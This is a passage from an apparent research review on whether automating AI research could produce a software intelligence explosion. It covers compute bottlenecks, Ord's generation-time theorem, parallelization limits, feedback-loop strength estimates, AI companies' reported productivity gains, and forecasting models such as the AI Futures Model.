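The other version measures compute by the number of experiments it can run at close to the size of the company's largest training runs. Because those runs grew so quickly, a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages even as each calculation became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of spending to compute, as they would if they couldn't do without such experiments. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers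 achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Data or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method of pricing compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to separate cause from effect | 2.77 | 0.13 |

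They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 is an important exception. A value below 1 makes a software explosion implausible in their model, although the margin of error here includes 1. The finding that labour can replace compute therefore depends partly on how we price compute.

The estimate based on near-frontier experiments has a more serious problem, which is that its data contain no direct evidence of what happens when the number of those experiments a company can run rises or falls. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on experimental compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of each company's training compute, a ratio taken from a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run never changes in the data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the fitted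 equation, which makes a close fit almost automatic.

The one-to-three ratio of experiment to training compute is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one, though the two sources may separate experiments from training differently. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, σ would not change, but if the ratio drifted over the decade, σ could change a great deal.

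Other inputs are rough too. The staff figures include people who don't do research, Whitfill and Wu estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and they partly guessed which chips each company was using. They present both results cautiously and don't say which version is right. In METR's July 2026 note, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list a shortage of experiments among several reasons why an acceleration might not last, but they don't consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

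### Can small experiments replace large ones?

The two estimates conflict because they rest on different assumptions about which experiments researchers need. If small experiments are enough, cheaper computing lets a company run more of them. If experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of them.

Researchers already train a series of small models, plot performance against compute, and extend the curve to predict how a much larger model will perform. Whitfill and Wu account for this with a multiplier. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. But a constant multiplier only gives a one-off boost and doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To overcome the compute bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better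 at extrapolating, so that ever smaller experiments were enough.

It isn't clear how far this could go. A researcher who tested an idea like the transformer only on small models might discard it, because most of its gains appear at large scale. A good enough theory of how gains change with scale could prevent this mistake, and a large AI workforce might develop one. Chan and colleagues consider the question unsettled because there is too little data.

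Forethought also replies that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given capability. The AI workforce and the number of experiments then both double, so neither limits the other. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, this restores the condition λ > β whatever the value of σ. The argument holds only if the test models stay at the same level of capability. A company that uses its efficiency gains to train better models, and needs test models to match, cannot run more experiments. It could hold its best models at one level for a while, but might then learn less and less about how to build smarter ones.

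Recent history is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which σ is zero and extrapolation does not improve. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of full-size experiments the world could run has fallen by about a quarter each year. Forethought argues that software progress would have slowed if such experiments were essential, and it did not. The evidence against a partial bottleneck is weaker, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period, which may have made up for the decline in experiments.

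Forethought also doubts that estimates from other industries apply. In those studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measured the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. Over longer periods, companies can reorganise their work around whatever is plentiful, for example by designing experiments more carefully and stopping unpromising ones early.

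Based on these arguments, Forethought expected σ to be between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, scarce compute would barely slow the early stages of an explosion but could halt it after software had improved by a few orders of magnitude. Forethought tentatively put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, defining an explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. The lower limit for σ comes mainly from a judgement that unlimited superintelligent researchers could surely speed up progress more than 30-fold, so someone who finds a lower ceiling believable has little reason to accept the range.

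AI companies hold the data that could narrow this disagreement. Yearly figures for the compute each company uses on experiments, broken down by experiment size, would replace the fixed ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for how much inference compute companies use for research, on which they found no public data. Records of past experiments would be even more informative. For each improvement a company adopted, it could report the smallest experiment that correctly predicted the gain at full size. If those experiments have stayed the same size while training runs have grown, researchers have been getting better at extrapolating, and a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle.

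## Limits from time and from dividing up research

Automated research takes time, however many chips and AI researchers a company has. When an AI system finds a better training method, the company has to train a new model with it, which can take months, before the improvement can speed up further research. The equation dA/dt = k·Aᵖ omits this delay, so every gain in A immediately speeds up the search for the next one.

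### What continuous equations leave out

The delay matters little at first and a great deal later. Take the case p = 2, with k set to 1 and A starting at 1, and compare it with a version in which gains affect the pace of research only at the end of each month:

| Months | A with continuous feedback | A with monthly feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 11 | 12 | 4.9 |
| 12 | infinite | 6.9 |
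| 18 | – | 5.9 million |

The two versions give similar results for the first six months. At one year, the continuous version reaches infinity, while the monthly version has grown only sevenfold. The monthly version then grows enormously but always remains finite.

The timing is also less certain when progress comes in separate improvements. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models progress as ideas that arrive at random times, rather than as a smooth process. It uses λ and β from Chan and colleagues' example and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. If each idea improves software by 1%, the singularity has a 90% chance of arriving after 15.5 to 17.9 months. If each idea doubles the quality of the software, the range widens to 9.7 to 31.9 months, so a forecaster who knew every parameter exactly could still be wrong by a year.

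Large, rare improvements would also make an explosion hard to recognise. If each idea doubled quality, even an observer who knew the starting rate of ideas and how sharply it would rise in an explosion would need to see nine ideas to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% chance of error. By then, the singularity would usually be less than three months away. Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

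### Ord's theorem

Ord calls the time that one trip round the feedback loop takes the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In Ord's model, each round adds a finite gain to A and takes a certain time. A then reaches infinity by a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total
- the gains add up to more than any finite total

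The proof has three cases. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A never passes that total. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and A passes every level before then.

Generation times can shrink towards zero without meeting the first condition. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. About 12,000 generations fit into the first ten years, and every later decade also contains a finite number. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. Even a modest gain, such as the same amount added each generation, is then enough for unlimited growth within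 those two years.

Ord gives two examples to show that meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In the first, generation times shrink as 1/n, where n is the number of the round, and each round multiplies A by 2 to the power A. A never reaches infinity. In the second, generation times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the gains shrink as 1/n, but A does reach infinity.

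These examples also show that we can infer little about speed from the theorem. If A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year, A in the first example has 620 digits after just over two years. In the second, A gains fewer than 70 points in fifty years and reaches infinity after about a century. The first example matters far more to anyone worried about the next decade.

Most estimates of an explosion use doubling times, which depend on both how long a round takes and how much it increases A. If every round takes a year and successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 1.5. But A stays finite at every date, because each round still takes a year. A shrinking doubling time is therefore evidence only that growth is accelerating.

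### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built an early model in which the rounds get shorter. In Ord's simplified version, computing speed doubles every two years while people design the chips. Once AI does the designing, each doubling also makes the designers twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes half a year, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

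Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make and test a new chip:

| Years | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum | Speed with human designers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 4 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 5.7 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | 8 |

The minimum first matters in the fifth round. From then on, speed doubles every three months, eight times as often as it did originally. This is ordinary exponential growth, at 16-fold a year. After six years, computers are about a thousand times as fast as they would have been with human designers.

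*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) uses a more cautious starting point and includes spending on computers. It assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years until AI systems match the whole community of computer scientists, and every two years after that. Spending on computers adds AI scientists, who make computing cheaper still. If a year's budget could buy a second such community at the starting price, the model reaches infinity in under five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually mean an equation has stopped being valid, but still thought a hundredfold increase within the 11 years very likely.

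The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar result with a different model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). There, each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed. Speed grows exponentially if people add knowledge at a steady rate, and reaches a singularity if computers do the work themselves. Ord credits Moravec with showing that a singularity does not require speed to grow exponentially from one generation to the next. The time per generation shrinks quickly enough if the second, third and fourth generations of machines are 4, 9 and 16 times as fast as the first, but not if they are 2, 3 and 4 times as fast.

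### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The three-month minimum led to exponential growth because every round doubled speed. If the percentage gains also increase from round to round, growth is faster than exponential, though the minimum still keeps the level finite on every date. For example, if a measure of AI capability rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continues, the measure reaches about 310 times its starting level after a year and eventually exceeds any exponential.

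In continuous equations, growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite looks like a rare exception. With dA/dt = k·Aᵖ, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Other equations, such as dA/dt = A·log A, avoid one, but their range is very narrow, and replacing log A with (log A)² brings the singularity back. In a model with rounds, growth is faster than exponential but never infinite whenever gains rise more than proportionally and generation times can't approach zero quickly enough to produce a singularity. Ord thinks it very unlikely that they can, and therefore calls this kind of growth "the default".

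Li and colleagues confirm this for the automated version of Jones's law. They assume that a gain in A immediately makes new ideas harder to find but enlarges the AI workforce only after a fixed delay. Any delay then prevents a singularity, whatever the value of r, but growth can still be very fast. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the number of times A has doubled eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If A has doubled 10 times, it will have doubled 20 times about half a year later, and 40 times about half a year after that.

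This result requires every part of the feedback to pass through the delay, but some loops take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Ord replies that these loops change only a small part of the system, so an agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold would soon run out of improvements unless the underlying model also got better. Better training methods take months to apply, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

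Ord's preferred picture has four stages. Progress is exponential while people do the research, then accelerates as AI takes over and rounds get shorter. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it levels off when AI approaches some ceiling. This picture assumes that each round brings the same percentage gain, which Ord considers plausible but does not derive from data. If the percentage gain rose from round to round, the third stage would look more like Li and colleagues' result.

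These limits don't make automated research safe or slow. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### How long a round takes

For language models, the main training run is probably the longest step in the loop. Chan and colleagues report that such runs can take three months or more. In their example of an explosion, the equation reaches infinity only about two months after the tenfold speed-up. That is shorter than one such run, so the end of the curve cannot describe a company that has to train each new model from scratch.

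Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 that the training time of leading language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected the growth to stop around 2027, when runs would reach about nine months. Run length is limited because a rival that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and overtake a company still finishing a very long run, as Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues explained in *The longest training run* (2022). They estimated the limit at 14 to 15 months.

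Faster progress lowers this limit. If technology improves at a continuous rate of g a year, a run of T years that ends on a given date produces effective compute in proportion to T·e^(−gT), because a longer run has more time but uses older technology. The best length is 1/g years. Epoch AI estimates yearly gains of 3-fold from algorithms and 1.35-fold from hardware, so g is about 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. If chips stopped improving and software progress became ten times faster, the best length would be about one month. A company would therefore have good reason to shorten its runs during an intelligence explosion.

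Halving the length of a training run on the same chips also halves the compute that goes into the model, so efficiency gains have to make up the difference. If efficiency quadruples between one model and the next, the company can halve the run and still double the model's effective compute. An endless series of runs lasting 100 days, 50 days, 25 days and so on would take only 200 days in total. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that speed up their own training in this way, though according to Ord they did not suggest that this could continue indefinitely.

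Forethought's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tentatively answers no. In its spreadsheet model, retraining makes an explosion take about three times as long if training runs initially last 100 days, and the explosion lasts more than ten months unless the inputs are very extreme. If runs initially last 30 days, it takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months.

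Companies could also avoid some retraining. They already improve finished models through post-training, which includes further training on particular tasks and better use of tools, and they can do this repeatedly with the same model. More efficient training would also help. Chan and colleagues list both workarounds but say it is unclear how far either can go. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, which would show whether those times are getting shorter.

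### How many researchers can work at once

A company with very short training runs might still struggle to make use of a million AI researchers. Jones's law puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) argues that the lack of a limit is implausible. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install and test them, and probably repeat the process several times.

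Better tools would let more engineers help. With an accurate enough simulator of the factory, for example, they could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools and methods parallelization technology. The research effort that counts is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that people or machines can divide up, coordinate and put back together.

AI research has both kinds of obstacle. Many calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't necessarily make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AIs that do research have some advantages, since they can start with identical knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and records. Solomonoff expected the parts of one large machine to cooperate so well that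 its scientific output would grow by a much larger factor than its capacity. But copies of today's models tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

What happens after full automation depends on how quickly the ceiling on useful researchers rises. To see this in Jones's law, take λ = 1 and β = 0.72. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but keeping up the same pace takes 65% more of them. Once the ceiling limits research, Trammell's three cases look like this:

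| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of efficiency | Change in the pace of progress | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | 21% faster | The usual explosion |
| 80% | 9% faster | A slower explosion |
| 65% | None | Exponential growth |

Even the last case allows a very large acceleration if the ceiling starts high. If the company could at first make good use of 100 times as many AI researchers as it has, progress with these values would accelerate until it was 100 times as fast, then settle into exponential growth. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to raise the ceiling sharply in one jump, and still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

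Estimates of r cannot show which case applies. Trammell believes that researchers have usually been scarcer than the means to coordinate them, so past data show little sign of the ceiling. An r below 1 still rules out an explosion in this model, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

Trammell therefore proposes an experiment in which larger and larger teams of AI agents get the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. If a thousand agents achieved barely more than a hundred, most of the extra agents would be duplicating work or getting in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how much more large teams could achieve with it. But because such a small model trains quickly, the experiment would reveal more about coordination than about the delays caused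 by leading companies' months-long training runs.

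## Several feedback loops together, and how strong they are today

A company can use better AI software to design chips and to improve the software further. It can also sell access to the software and spend the money on more chips and staff. Together, several such loops can make progress accelerate even when each is too weak to do so alone. An r below 1 for AI software therefore doesn't rule out an explosion.

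### Research that speeds up other research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model. In its technological loop, research in one sector, such as AI software or computer hardware, makes research in other sectors more productive. In its economic loop, higher output pays for more research, which raises output again. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

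To write this in symbols, call the things that accumulate X₁, X₂ and so on. They might be algorithmic efficiency, the quality of chips and the stock of computing equipment. Let Mᵢⱼ be the percentage by which a 1% rise in Xⱼ increases the speed at which Xᵢ rises. These numbers form a grid, or matrix, M. In the notation of Cunningham and colleagues, growth is explosive when:

ρ(M) > 1

ρ(M) is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops. Suppose there are only two sectors, software and hardware, and a 1% improvement in either one makes its own progress 0.8% faster and the other's 0.3% faster. Alone, growth in each sector would slow, because 0.8 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each becomes 1.1% faster, so ρ(M) is 1.1 and growth accelerates. If the effect on the other sector were only 0.1%, ρ(M) would be 0.9 and growth would slow.

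*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies similar mathematics to rival companies, which hire each other's staff and learn from each other's methods. If two companies each had internal feedback of 0.7 and gained another 0.4 from each other's improvements, the pair would be self-amplifying even though neither company would be on its own. An estimate of feedback based on one company's data could therefore be too low.

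### The six-year simulation

In an illustrative simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same economists, explains what drives the model's results. The threshold for explosive growth depends on labour's share of the economy, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each field, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector. If AI has automated the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive when that share is only 13%. At 8%, the long-run growth rate doubles. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of goods and services, because diminishing returns have been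 much weaker in hardware than elsewhere.

These low thresholds assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1, which means that enough AI labour can always make up for scarce human work. If AI does 5% of tasks, a millionfold increase in AI labour then doubles output. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the American economy, the same increase would raise output by at most 8%. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, and find that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. But the six-year calculation leaves bottlenecks out. It also starts with software research fully automated, which may be the hardest step. Finally, a singularity requires feedback with no minimum delay.

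An economy that passes the threshold may still take a long time to explode. In the equation dA/dt = k·Aᵖ, the time until the explosion is 1/((p − 1)·g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. With p at 1.1, an economy initially growing 3% a year takes 333 years, while a technology initially growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year takes ten. Davidson and colleagues also warn that the wait could be many decades when feedback is barely strong enough. The six-year result therefore depends on how fast AI is already improving as well as on the strength of the loops.

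### The strength of a loop

Davidson and colleagues work out what would happen once AI had automated a given share of work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong feedback is today. They draw AI progress as a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, and the strength of each arrow is an elasticity. In what they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms.

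The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one very weak arrow makes the whole loop weak. The core loop can sustain an acceleration by itself if:

r × u × c > 1

Here r is the returns to research effort, u is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point of AI capability, and c is the number of points that algorithms add for each proportional rise in their efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and use these values:

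- r is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year.
- c is 6.5, which means each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- u is about 0.09 at most. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If AI had since made staff four times as productive, as a poll at Anthropic suggests, each point would have added about 9%.

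The product is about 0.56. Suppose a new idea doubles algorithmic efficiency. AI capability then rises by 4.5 points, which multiplies research effort by 1.48. With r at 1, the extra effort eventually multiplies efficiency by another 1.48. The next round multiplies it by 1.25, and the one after that by 1.13. The gains shrink until the effect dies out, leaving efficiency at nearly five times its starting level.

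For the loop to sustain itself, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but has been getting stronger. Their 9% is an average over 16 points, so the recent gain per point could be higher. If productivity had gone from twice to four times its original level over the last four points, the gain over those points would be 19% each, above the 15% needed.

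Their conclusion also depends on which published estimates they use. They cite three for the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency: 3-fold for the main training run, and 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole process of building a model. Keeping the growth of research inputs at threefold, the strength of the loop is:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | If AI has doubled research productivity | If AI has quadrupled it |
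|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the last combination passes the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research inputs may also have grown much more than threefold, which would mean a lower r and a weaker loop. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had risen 100-fold in six months.

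The calculation leaves out economic loops, partly because they are slower. With the core loop at 0.56, they would have to supply the other 0.44 to bring the total to 1. If spending on training compute rises in proportion to output, each extra point of capability would have to raise output by about 7%. That is far too high for a whole economy, whose output would have almost tripled over those 16 points, but it may not be for a single AI company. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But revenue also grows when new customers adopt existing models, and the companies' budgets come largely from investors. Nobody has yet separated these effects.

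### Narrow and broad skill

The core loop depends only on the skills that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide capability into a narrow part, which feeds back into research, and a broad part, which raises economic output. If better algorithms added less and less to broad capability, AI research could speed up while growth in broad capability did not.

Suppose feedback through narrow skill has a total strength of 1.1, so algorithmic progress accelerates. If each 1% rise in efficiency also weakens the effect of algorithms on broad skill by 0.2%, the total for broad skill is 0.9, and its growth slows. This could happen if broad skill required data that AI companies could not easily collect. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, mainly in work that computers can check, such as software, games and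 mathematics. It might still spread to broad skill if, for example, AI that was very good at optimising benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn new jobs from a few examples.

### What AI companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Chan and colleagues note that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They also report that by August, AI was completing 26% of research and development work under only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI.

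Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Choosing what to do next is harder for AI models. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

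OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that AI agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, they had worked less than the human staff. OpenAI believes it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

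### Why these figures are not a speed-up

Writing code is only part of research. If it took 30% of a project's time and AI did all of it instantly, the project would finish at most 1.43 times as fast. Extra code also creates work, and Anthropic now finds that people cannot review code as quickly as AI writes it. A writer for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

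Measures of effort have similar problems. OpenAI counts the time agents run, so an agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic, which an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so the fixes did not save it four years of work.

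Controlled trials avoid some of these problems by comparing similar tasks with and without AI. But both of METR's trials with programmers used tools much weaker than today's, so neither gives a good estimate of the current benefit. The newer trial also understated the benefit at the time if participants held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI. In the earlier trial, AI slowed programmers down although they believed it had sped them up, which is still a good reason to distrust polls in which staff estimate their own productivity.

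Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. Technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times in a survey METR published in May 2026. METR (2026) also reviewed a model-use survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

Even a true fourfold gain in labour would speed up progress by less than four times, because research also needs compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that progress would double if staff worked about 5 times as fast. It suggests that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model would put the required speedup at around 8 times, while Anthropic's own statement implies about 40. If the relationship has a constant elasticity, a fourfold gain in labour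 would make progress 1.8, 1.6 or 1.3 times as fast, respectively.

### A direct estimate of the speed-up

METR has also tried to measure the pace of progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The staff would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

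On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks.

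Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), this claim was less certain in the private version of the report, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if automated research is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold.

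A doubling of the pace is a large effect, but it does not mean that progress can keep accelerating by itself. While staff and chips keep growing, a loop of strength s multiplies the long-run growth they produce by 1/(1 − s), so a loop of only 0.5 would double the pace and then hold it there. If staff and chips stopped growing, progress would slow down again.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than feedback. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on its index became 90% faster in April 2024, when AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems step by step. According to Burtsev, feedback can also pass the threshold before progress visibly speeds up. To detect this, researchers would have to follow several generations of models and compare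 how much each one helps research with how much harder further improvements have become.

### Data that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could share to help outsiders estimate the strength of the core loop:

| Part of the loop | Data they ask for |
|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (r) | Training compute of models since 2024; yearly research spending, divided between staff, experiments and running AI researchers; staff numbers by role and seniority |
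| Effect of AI capability on research (u) | The share of technical advances that AI produces; AI's results on real training problems; controlled trials of more capable models |
| Effect of algorithms on capability (c) | Algorithmic efficiency at several scales of compute |

Like Ho and Whitfill, they suggest a randomised experiment, but theirs would vary research teams' labour as well as their experimental compute. This would be expensive, though using AI agents instead of people would make it cheaper. A company could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little extra progress from doubling either alone but a great deal from doubling both, people and compute would be poor substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips would be a serious obstacle.

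Companies could also track how researchers divide their time. If they spend more and more of it checking AI's work, review is probably limiting progress. OpenAI already sorts what its agents write into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures in a standard form, because companies first use their best research systems internally, where outsiders cannot see them. OpenAI also supports requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

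The most useful number to estimate would be u, on which Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence. A company could estimate it by randomly assigning an older model to some research teams and a newer one to others, then comparing how many improvements each group finds. The threshold would be a 15% difference in research output for models one point apart, which would be hard to distinguish from chance, but a doubling for models five points apart, which a much smaller trial could detect.

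## Complete forecasting models, their results and their record

To forecast when AI will take over AI research, a modeller has to estimate the strength of today's feedback, project the growth in chips and staff, convert AI progress into a share of work automated, and define a milestone. Nobody has measured everything these steps require, so every complete model includes some guesses.

### From the brain to time horizons

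Older forecasts were based on comparisons with the human brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the brain, and gave 2050 as the median date for AI with an impact as great as the Industrial Revolution. Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept this kind of training requirement but let AI speed up research before the requirement was met. It divided software and hardware research into many tasks and assumed how much more effective compute AI would need to do all of them than to do 20% of them. As AI automated tasks, software improved according to a version of Jones's law, and better software raised effective compute, which allowed AI to automate more tasks.

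With Davidson's original inputs, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), updating the inputs without changing the equations moves the forecast about a decade earlier, to medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while Epoch AI's related GATE model gives 2034.

### The AI Futures Model

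AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which a company automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, all during 2027. The group's December 2025 model uses METR's time horizons as its benchmark instead of the brain. Its simulations follow a leading AI company through three stages.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that the company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using for programming. Forecasters choose the time horizon an automated coder would need, extend METR's trend to find the effective compute that corresponds to that horizon, and simulate how long the company would take to reach that level of compute. The simulation allows for slower growth in chips and staff, and for AI speeding up research before it can do all the coding.

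In the second stage, AI takes over what the group calls "research taste", the judgement needed to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and the company no longer needs people for its research. How long that takes depends on how good AI's judgement already is, how quickly it improves, and how much a shortage of experimental compute limits the benefit of automated coding.

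The third stage is the possible explosion. It ends with superintelligence, which the group defines by a gap: at virtually all cognitive tasks, the AI is ahead of the best people by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. Better judgement gets more progress out of each experiment, so the model covers smarter researchers as well as more numerous ones. Whether judgement alone can make progress accelerate depends on three estimates:

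- how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median one
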